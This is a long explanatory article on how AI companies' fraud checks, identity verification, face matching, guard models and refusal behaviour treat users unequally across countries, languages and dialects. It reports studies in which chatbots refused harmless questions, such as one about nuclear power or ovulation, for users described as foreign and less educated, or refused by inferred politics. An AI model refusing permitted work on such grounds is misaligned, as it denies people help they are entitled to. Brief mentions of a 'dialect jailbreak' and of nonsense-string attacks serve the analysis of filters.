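Asha's phone number starts with +91, the prefix for India. A service may treat a prefix as risky because many abusive accounts have used it, perhaps because SIM cards are cheap there or because local sellers rent out numbers for a few minutes at a time. Mobile providers also reassign disused numbers, so a new customer can be judged on a previous user's activity, as Asha can be with an IP address.

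Some prefixes are also risky because fraudsters can earn money from the text messages themselves. The service that sends a text pays a fee, part of which goes to the network that receives it. A fraudster arranges for a dishonest network or middleman to share that fee, then uses a program to request thousands of codes for numbers on that network. If each text costs the service 20 cents, 50,000 requests cost it $10,000, and a fraudster who gets half the money makes $5,000. In a country where a text costs one cent, the same number of requests would earn $250. Fraudsters therefore favour countries that are expensive to text.

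The service receives many requests for codes that nobody enters, and it may limit or block the whole prefix. The fraudsters weren't interested in using an AI model, so the block isn't based on how people in that country use one, but it still prevents honest people there from signing up. Unreliable networks can make this worse, because codes that never arrive also go unentered, and the service can mistake this for fraud.

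Sending the code through WhatsApp avoids the fees for text messages. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists 12 countries where users have this option, including India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Ukraine and Vietnam. It gives no reason for choosing these countries. The reason could be text fraud, expensive texts, poor delivery or the popularity of WhatsApp, so the list doesn't show that OpenAI considers these countries' phone prefixes risky. For Asha, the option only adds another way to get access.

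### When AI companies ask for a document

If a card and a phone number don't resolve a service's doubts about a user, it can ask for an identity document. Anthropic began introducing this check in April 2026, when TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users would soon have to provide one. Anthropic describes a narrower policy, under which it may ask a user for a document when she tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Asha might therefore get a request after being flagged, but a request doesn't mean she has been flagged.

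OpenAI is similarly brief about what triggers a request. *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally needs more information to confirm that users are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI also requires verification for some products and models, under rules set out in *API Organization Verification*. Neither company's pages report how often it asks people in each country, so the pages can't show whether honest users in some regions get more requests.

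Anthropic accepts identity documents from "most countries", while OpenAI requires one from a country or territory it supports. OpenAI's list includes poorer countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh, but the rule still affects people who have left an unsupported country. Someone who has moved from one to Lisbon can't use her passport from that country, even though OpenAI supports Portugal. OpenAI does accept residence permits, so she could use a Portuguese one if she has received it and it has her photo.

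Both companies would accept an Indian passport from Asha. If she doesn't have one and keeps her other documents in a government phone app, she will have to find the originals, since OpenAI refuses digital IDs too.

The consequences of failing also differ. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who run out of them. OpenAI doesn't allow manual overrides, and some users may not get a second try. An honest user who fails OpenAI's check for a new model can't use that model, but she keeps her account and the access she already had.

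### Reading the document

An identity document check begins with a photo of the document. Software has to recognise the document type, read the text, and look for signs of forgery. Each country has its own designs, often several generations of them, and some documents use scripts that the software may read badly.

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that a language mismatch in the text-reading software had locked their identity check. A reply said that the system didn't support retries and that support staff couldn't reset it. Without a retry or reset, a reading error could lead to a lasting refusal, though one complaint doesn't establish how common this is or whether the user identified the cause correctly.

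Document checks can be poor even on familiar designs. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems in 2025, using documents from Maryland and California along with fraudulent ones. Only one system met the target for keeping forgeries out, and only one, a different one, met the target for not rejecting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. An AI company's supplier has to handle documents from most of the world, but a test on documents from two American states can't show whether it rejects Indian documents more often than Polish ones.

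### Matching the face

The service may then ask for a selfie and compare it with the photo on the document. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold.

Face-matching software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it accepts photos of two different people as the same person, which could let a thief use Asha's stolen passport. In a false non-match, it rejects two photos of the same person, which could lock Asha out. Researchers in this field call a false match a "false positive", but the mistake that flags an innocent user is the false non-match. The largest regional gaps are in false matches, so it is easy to misquote them as gaps in how often innocent users are flagged.

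The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most extensive measurements of both. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photos of 8.5 million people, from US immigration, visa, border and police records. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photos, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. But several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which fits NIST's view that training on too few faces from a group can cause such gaps.

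False non-matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three. In the lower-quality photos taken at border crossings, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

More recent figures also show large differences in false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold, comparing different men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

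| Country of birth | Chance that two different men match | Compared with Poland |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 6.5 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 9 times |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 15 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times |

The 15-fold gap means that a young man with a stolen Ghanaian passport would have a better chance of passing an identity check than one with a stolen Polish passport, if each man came from the same country as his victim. It doesn't mean that an honest Ghanaian is 15 times as likely to fail the check. Nor does it mean that face matching has become fairer since 2019, because the older range covered many algorithms and more kinds of people.

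For honest users, the quality of the photos matters more. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the example of too little light on a dark-skinned face, or too much on a fair one. NIST measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality airport photos with good portraits. An AI company's check relies on the user's own phone and lighting, and on a small printed photo that may be nine years old, so NIST's rates don't apply directly.

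A test for the US General Services Administration came closer to these conditions. Nearly 4,000 volunteers tried five commercial systems that match a selfie to a document. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reported that two systems worked equally well for all demographic groups, two did worse for at least one group, and the fifth wrongly rejected about 53% of genuine users. One of the uneven systems rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. The test compared groups of American volunteers, not users in different countries, but the results suggest that an honest user's chance of being accepted depends heavily on which supplier a company chooses. A later Homeland Security test also found large differences between systems, with 10 of 16 meeting all its minimum standards for selfie matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results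 show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

The number of attempts users get also affects how many are locked out. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 3% of honest users from one region and 1% from another. If each attempt were independent, allowing three attempts would cut the share locked out to about 3 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But a user whose passport photo is old and blurred has the same photo each time. If all the failures were of that kind, the rates would stay at 3% and 1%.

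When a service searches a whole database of faces, for example to see whether a new user is someone it has already banned, a false match would flag an innocent person for a stranger's conduct. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an algorithm whose false-alarm rate in such searches was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match but probably explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page on verification mentions such a search.

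## How the language of a prompt changes its risk score

Once her account is open, Asha asks her biology question in Hindi about badly canned food, and a classmate asks the same question in English. The service scores both with a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The questions are equally harmless, but Asha's may get a higher risk score because of what the model learned about Hindi during training.

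### Translating only the harmful examples

A guard model learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. If all of them are in English, it tends to miss harmful prompts in other languages. To fix this in an early version of their open guard model, HaloGuard, researchers at Astroware AI and India's Karunya Institute translated the harmful examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the model then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence.

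Suppose a training set has 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless prompts in English, plus 10,000 harmful prompts in Chinese. A model can classify all 10,000 Chinese prompts correctly by flagging everything in Chinese script, whatever it says. That rule is much easier to learn than the difference between a dangerous request and an innocent one, and the training set has no harmless Chinese prompts that the rule would get wrong.

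To fix this, the developers included every language in both the harmful and the harmless examples. They divided their safety policy into 2,940 narrow topics, and for each harmful topic they generated a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same subject and vocabulary. For example, a prompt about using an accelerant to burn down a building would be paired with one about how fire investigators detect accelerants. They then translated both prompts into the other languages, for a total of 46 languages. Chinese script now appeared in harmless examples too, so the model could no longer rely on it to identify harmful prompts.

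HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The table shows how both performed on a multilingual test after the repair.

| Language of the prompts | Harmful share of training examples | False-positive rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
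| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

By this measure, the repair worked for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the smaller model flagged harmless prompts about as often as in English. It failed for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where the model flagged roughly two-thirds of harmless prompts.

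The developers compare these results with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from seven English benchmarks with different prompts. The comparison makes every other group look far worse than English, but it mixes differences between languages with differences between tests. The developers also report the larger model's English rate inconsistently, as 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.7% in different places, in addition to the 16.1% in the multilingual results.

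The Indic figure of 68.5% probably describes Hindi alone, which is bad news for Asha. Hindi is the only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark made largely of translated English prompts, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The smaller model's overall false-positive rate of 23.9% is the average across the benchmark's 17 languages. Safety benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so 68.5% is not the chance that the model would flag an everyday question in Hindi.

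The developers attribute the repair's failure in these languages to a shortage of harmful training examples, and they say that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest harmful shares. But in their own figures, the other three non-English groups have smaller harmful shares and much lower false-positive rates. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a model flag less often. The developers also say that Indic languages need more and cleaner harmless examples close to the boundary. This may be more plausible, although such examples already make up a larger share of the training data for Indic languages than for any other group.

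Whatever the cause, the model flags more harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones in Hindi than in English. This means it is worse at telling the two apart in Hindi, because if it only scored all Hindi prompts higher, it would miss fewer harmful ones. Raising the threshold for Hindi would therefore reduce false flags but let more harmful prompts through.

The translated data also leaves out some of the ways people write. The developers told the translating models to write Hindi in Devanagari script, never in Latin letters, but many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones, often with English words mixed in. If Asha does this, her prompt will look like neither the Hindi nor the English that HaloGuard learned from. The developers acknowledge that the model covers mixed-language prompts only partly.

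HaloGuard's method comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are also trained on examples generated from a written policy. The two companies used different data and models, so HaloGuard's error rates can't be used to estimate Anthropic's. But they show that a competent team that knew about the problem and tried to fix it could still release a guard model with a very high false-positive rate in one of the world's most widely spoken languages.

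### Labels that penalise a dialect

Pairing harmful and harmless examples helps only if the labels are right. In many older datasets, people decided which messages were offensive, and their mistakes could depend on how the writer spoke.

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a group of dialects with their own consistent grammar. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that features of these dialects correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American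 English than in standard American English.

A higher flag rate doesn't by itself prove a higher false-positive rate, as groups A and B in the first section's table showed. But Sap and colleagues also tested the labelling. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

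Developers can find it hard to notice errors that a classifier learns from its annotators. Suppose annotators wrongly label 5% of harmless posts in standard English as offensive, and 10% of harmless posts in African American English. A classifier that copies the annotators perfectly will wrongly flag harmless posts in the dialect twice as often. It will still get a perfect score if its developers test it on other posts labelled by the same people.

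A classifier can also learn the contexts a word usually appears in instead of its meaning in a given sentence. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested two research models and two commercial moderation services on harmless sentences in which members of a group used a slur for themselves. Sabadin and colleagues report that the systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly. The systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

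Newer benchmarks, including English ones, still contain wrong labels. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its model disagreed with a benchmark and judged the benchmark wrong in 731. Typical errors were "harmful" labels on a request for a joke about men and on a Spanish question about how to look through someone's Facebook photos. The team was assessing its own model against its own policy, so it had a motive to side with the model. But it accepted that 97% of the false positives it reviewed were the model's mistakes, which makes its judgement more credible.

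Later work on regional varieties of English partly differs from the 2019 findings. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Alibaba's Qwen model never refused. Google's Gemma 3 12B evaded the task 95 times in about 2,200 attempts when the instruction was in standard English, 116 times in African American English and 16 times in Singlish.

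Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past the model's safety training. They mainly compare prompts in dialect with standard English prompts in which the user states his race or nationality. African American English made little difference compared with standard English prompts that stated no identity. Nearly all of Gemma's failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were explicit refusals on policy grounds.

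The experiment also differs from the earlier ones in that only the instruction was in dialect, while the sentence to complete stayed in standard English, and in that the researchers wrote the dialect with a language model's help instead of collecting it from speakers. It also tested whether a chatbot would answer, rather than how a classifier would score the prompt. So the results can't show that current classifiers have stopped penalising dialects, but they are a reason not to assume that every AI system treats dialect as a sign of danger.

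Biased classifiers can have a longer-lasting effect if developers use them to clean training data. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English from the text used to train language models. The dialect made up at most 0.18% of the documents in the major datasets they examined. A model trained on the filtered text has fewer examples of harmless speech in the dialect to learn from.

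### Text that is too surprising or too predictable

A filter can also treat languages differently without any labels, by measuring how surprising a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "she washed her", it might give "hands" a high probability and "piano" a very low one. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a whole text:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

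Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on for all *n* words. If a text has three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. The more predictable the text, the lower its perplexity.

Some attacks on language models add strings of apparent nonsense to a harmful request, so a service might block any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Suppose the filter uses a model trained mostly on English and on hardly any Yoruba. Its perplexity might be about 20 for ordinary English, 2,000 for the nonsense, and 1,500 for an ordinary Yoruba sentence. A threshold of 1,000 would block both the attack and a Nigerian student's homework question in Yoruba. This is a particular risk for low-resource languages, which have little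 text available for training models.

The effect of language on the score depends on how the model splits up text. If it processes Hindi byte by byte, two of the three bytes in each letter are almost completely predictable, which lowers the average surprise. The same filter could therefore allow Asha's Hindi prompt and block the Yoruba one, and its developers would have to test each language to find out whether it does.

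An automated check used by the HaloGuard team failed in a similar way on Amharic, a low-resource Ethiopian language. The team used another language model to verify that translated harmful prompts kept their original meaning. In a trial, it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks and a manual review found to be accurate. The team switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The check tested meaning instead of perplexity, but such errors are to be expected from a model that handles a language poorly.

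Language models tend to choose likely words, so many detectors of AI-written text treat low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign that a machine wrote the text. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple sentences, so a detector can mistake their writing for a machine's.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven mislabelled 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning a language model could predict their wording more easily.

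The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average rate of AI labels fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that word choice caused much of the gap. But ChatGPT had edited both sets, so an AI label on a simplified American essay was no longer clearly wrong. The TOEFL result reflects worse on the detectors, because they labeled fewer essays as AI-written after an AI had edited them.

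The samples were small, and the writers differed in more than their first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum, while the American writers were about 13 and answered different questions. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 61% figure therefore applies only to seven detectors in 2023, and current ones could be better or worse.

In a larger comparison, Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a major AI conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers accounted for review scores. Perplexity therefore varied by region among professional researchers too, although an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

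An AI provider has little reason to care whether Asha wrote her own prompt, but a social network looking for fake accounts might care a great deal whether she wrote her own posts. If the network treated predictable English as a sign of a bot, it would flag careful second-language writers more often. One service's filter could then flag Asha's Hindi because it is hard to predict, while another service's filter flags her English because it is easy to predict.

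### What users say about themselves

Asha might also mention that she is a student in India, perhaps so that the model will explain things at the right level. Some services can store these details and use them in later conversations. The model itself may then refuse a question that it would have answered for someone else. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it can happen even if no separate classifier has flagged anything.

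In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English. The table shows how often the model didn't choose an answer, which the researchers counted as a refusal.

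| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude 3 Opus refused users much more often when their biography described them as both foreign and less educated, but either trait alone made almost no difference. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused this group no more often than users without a biography.

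Some of Claude's refusals were clearly false alarms about misuse. One question asked for the radioactive process used in nuclear power plants and in one type of bomb. Claude refused to answer an Iranian user with little schooling, saying the information would be illegal and unethical, but it answered correctly for everyone else. Other refusals had nothing to do with danger. Claude refused to say when ovulation usually occurs, objecting that the question was unrelated to the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. The 10.9% is therefore too high an estimate of how often the model suspected these users of misuse.

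The biographies of foreign users with little education were also in broken English, which makes it hard to separate the effect of nationality from that of language. A second experiment reduces this problem by using pairs of biographies with very similar wording that differed only in education. With the American pair, Claude's share of correct answers on the science questions fell from 94.1% for the more educated user to 91.7% for the less educated one. With the Iranian pair, it fell from 94.8% to 69.3%. These figures count refusals as incorrect answers, but the large drop again appeared only when the user was both foreign and less educated.

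Models can also infer things the user hasn't stated. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests that it sometimes refused, such as how people cheat on tests. Before each request, an invented user introduced themselves. When users asked for conservative political arguments, the model refused 76% of requests from liberals and 44% from conservatives. When they asked for liberal arguments, it refused 40% of requests from liberals and 68% from conservatives. It treated fans of American football teams with conservative followings more like conservatives, even if they hadn't mentioned politics.

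GPT-3.5 also refused Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups. However, Li and colleagues used only five biographies for each group, all written by ChatGPT. Refusal rates for requests for prohibited information differed significantly even between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the ethnic gap for those requests could come from incidental details in the biographies. All the invented users were American residents, so the study can't show how the model would treat someone writing from India.

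Newer models still respond to biographies, though in different ways. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the user, then asked them political survey questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 25.5% of the time for conservatives, 16.2% for liberals and 11.9% for users described as politically neutral. Among ethnic groups, it declined most often for White users, at 22%. GPT-6 Luna declined only 2.4% of the time overall, and no trait changed its rate by five percentage points or more.

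Like Li and colleagues' results, these show that a user's politics can affect refusals, but they don't replicate the higher rate for Asian-Americans. The questions were also quite different. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72% of the questions about abortion, but declining to give an opinion on abortion is different from flagging the user for misuse. Education changed the refusal rates of the two Llama models in the study by no more than six percentage points.

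Adding a user biography can make some models refuse more often. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with a short biography, and 46% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. If a study compares foreign users with users who have no biography, this increase could look like a reaction to nationality. This effect doesn't explain the result for Claude 3 Opus, because its refusal rate fell slightly when the biography was American.

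Other evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk in some model families and grown in others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on identities such as a Black or Muslim person, then gave them simple tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Among Google's models, refusals rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. The identity was assigned to the model instead of the user, so this is only indirect evidence about how a model would treat Asha.

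Haq and Saldías did test a stated nationality. Gemma 3 was 1.8 percentage points less likely to refuse or evade a request from a user who said he was Singaporean than from one who said he was White, but 7.5 points more likely if the user said he was Black. The Singaporean user was a sales executive who wrote in standard English. A test closer to the case Claude 3 Opus got wrong would have a foreign user with little schooling ask a current model about nuclear power.

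## Measured error rates across languages

Comparing a guard model's false-positive and miss rates across languages requires harmless and harmful text in each language, preferably checked by native speakers. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published such a comparison of five freely available systems in eleven languages, alongside their review of dialect bias.

The test sentences came from HateCheck, a set of short sentences about hate speech, and its multilingual version. The harmless sentences resemble hate because they mention a minority, quote an insult to object to it, or swear without attacking anyone. The hateful ones contain no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. A system that relies on suspicious words should therefore do badly on both.

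### Five systems in eleven languages

The five systems were a list of offensive words, a classifier for toxic text, and three guard models (PolyGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters). Each language had about 900 harmless sentences and 140 hateful ones, but in most languages the guard models were tested on only about 420 of the harmless sentences. The table shows results for three of the systems, in percent.

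| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 | 62.9 | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 | 75.0 | 26.1 | 11.4 | 59.1 | 1.4 |
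| Dutch | 30.8 | 67.1 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 58.9 | 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 12.3 | 63.6 | 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 | 73.6 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 | 85.0 | 31.1 | 18.6 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The share of harmless sentences flagged depended much more on the guard model than on the language. PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69% of them, depending on the language, and the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% to 31%. For both models, the spread across languages was no larger than chance would produce.

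Miss rates varied much more between languages. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 9% to 24% of the hateful sentences in nine of the languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters). PolyGuard missed at most 6% in the same nine languages, 16% in Arabic and 40% in romanised Hindi. On this test, people who write in Arabic or romanised Hindi got much less protection from hate, but the evidence that they got more false flags is weak.

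Sabadin and colleagues argue that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers both by missing harmful content and by flagging harmless sentences, since it flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. Their statistics support only the claim about missed content. The misses in Arabic clearly exceed what chance would produce, but PolyGuard's false-positive rates across languages had a range of 12.3 percentage points, and chance alone would be expected to produce a range of 12.6.

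The word list flagged English speakers most because it covers English best. It caught hateful sentences largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false flags. A longer English list raised the share of harmless sentences flagged from 53% to 70% and cut the share of hateful sentences missed from 61% to 46%, much as lowering a flagging threshold would.

The toxicity classifier's error rates differed between languages by more than chance would explain. It flagged 39% of harmless sentences in Dutch and 62% in Mandarin. Part of the reason is calibration, or how closely a score matches the true probability of harm. The classifier flagged anything scoring above 0.5 in both French and Portuguese, but a typical harmless sentence scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It therefore flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed more hate in French.

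Separate thresholds for each language could even out errors of this kind, but they can't help a model that can't distinguish hate from harmless speech. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a system scores a random harmful sentence above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.84 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Native speakers who had labelled the same sentences scored the equivalent of 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92, so the Arabic and Hindi sentences were not impossibly hard.

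In romanised Hindi, the small and large Qwen3Guard models both had an AUC of 0.54. In the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 with the small model to 0.81 with the large one.

These figures come from a difficult and rather artificial test. Many of the sentences are templates with different words filled in, and the harmless ones deliberately resemble hate speech, so PolyGuard would flag far fewer ordinary messages. The guard models' developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. The languages tested are all fairly well resourced, so the gaps are probably smaller than they would be for Yoruba or Amharic. Some labels are also doubtful, because French annotators called 55% of the French sentences labelled harmless hateful.

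The authors also have a commercial interest. Two founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. Their paper argues that existing systems look too much at words and too little at behaviour, and their company favours looking at behaviour. They tested none of its products, though, and published their code and the result for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

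### Why romanised Hindi looks fairly treated

False-positive rates alone can be misleading for Hindi. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, but it flagged no hateful ones either, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. All three guard models had their lowest false-positive rate in romanised Hindi but also missed more hate there than in any other language.

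Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 20% of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi and 23% of the hateful ones, compared with 26% and 91% in English. PolyGuard flagged 57% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 60% of the hateful ones. A flag from either model therefore carried almost no information about whether a Hindi sentence was hateful.

This could hurt Asha even if the models flagged her no more often than her English-speaking classmates. If 1% of the sentences in each language were hateful and Qwen3Guard-8B made errors at the rates above, about 3.4% of its flags in English would be correct, compared with 1.1% in romanised Hindi. A service that treated flags in both languages as equally strong evidence would give too much weight to those in romanised Hindi.

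HaloGuard showed the opposite problem, flagging harmless Hindi prompts in Devanagari far more often than harmless English ones. The two results came from different models and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the script. Still, they show that a single error rate for "Hindi" may not describe how a service treats Asha, who might use Devanagari in an essay and Latin letters on her phone.

### How large a gap chance produces

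When researchers test many languages, some will look worse than others by chance. Sabadin and colleagues illustrate this with ten languages that all have a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the lowest and highest measured rates averages 9.2 percentage points.

The arithmetic is fairly simple. With 100 cases, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

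√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of ten random results differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average, or roughly 9.2 points with 100 cases per language. Using 400 cases per language halves the expected gap to 4.6 points. Testing 20 languages with 100 cases each widens the gap to 11.1 points.

To test whether a gap in error rates between languages could be due to chance, the researchers pool the results from all the languages and randomly reassign them, keeping the number for each language the same. They record the new gap and repeat this thousands of times. If the observed gap is no larger than most of the random ones, it is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

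The estimates of the gap expected by chance randomly distribute whole templates instead of single sentences, because a system that misjudges one sentence tends to misjudge others from the same template. The hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences. Even so, Qwen3Guard-8B's miss rate varied by 69 points across languages, far more than the 24 expected by chance.

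A gap within the range of chance doesn't prove that a system treats languages equally. PolyGuard could flag Arabic speakers several percentage points more often than English speakers, and this test might not detect it.

For a system with a 10% error rate, the researchers recommend about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher, and about 800 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Harmless and harmful text each require that many cases, so a study of ten languages would need 4,000 cases for the larger difference and 16,000 for the smaller one. Building the cases from templates would raise these numbers.

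### Scores that combine the two errors

Most published tests of guard models don't give a false-positive rate for each language, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does. They give an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful text caught:

F1 = 2 × harmful flagged / (2 × harmful flagged + harmless flagged + harmful missed)

On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a cautious guard might flag 60 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, while a suspicious guard might flag all 100 harmful prompts and 67 harmless ones. Both would have an F1 score of 75%, but only the second would cause trouble for users who send harmless prompts.

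This limits what readers can learn from the largest comparisons. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard model of the same name and compared it with other systems, including commercial moderation services. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of prompts, in English and on average in other languages.

| System | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
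|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PolyGuard | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| Perspective API | 53.8 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 6.6 |

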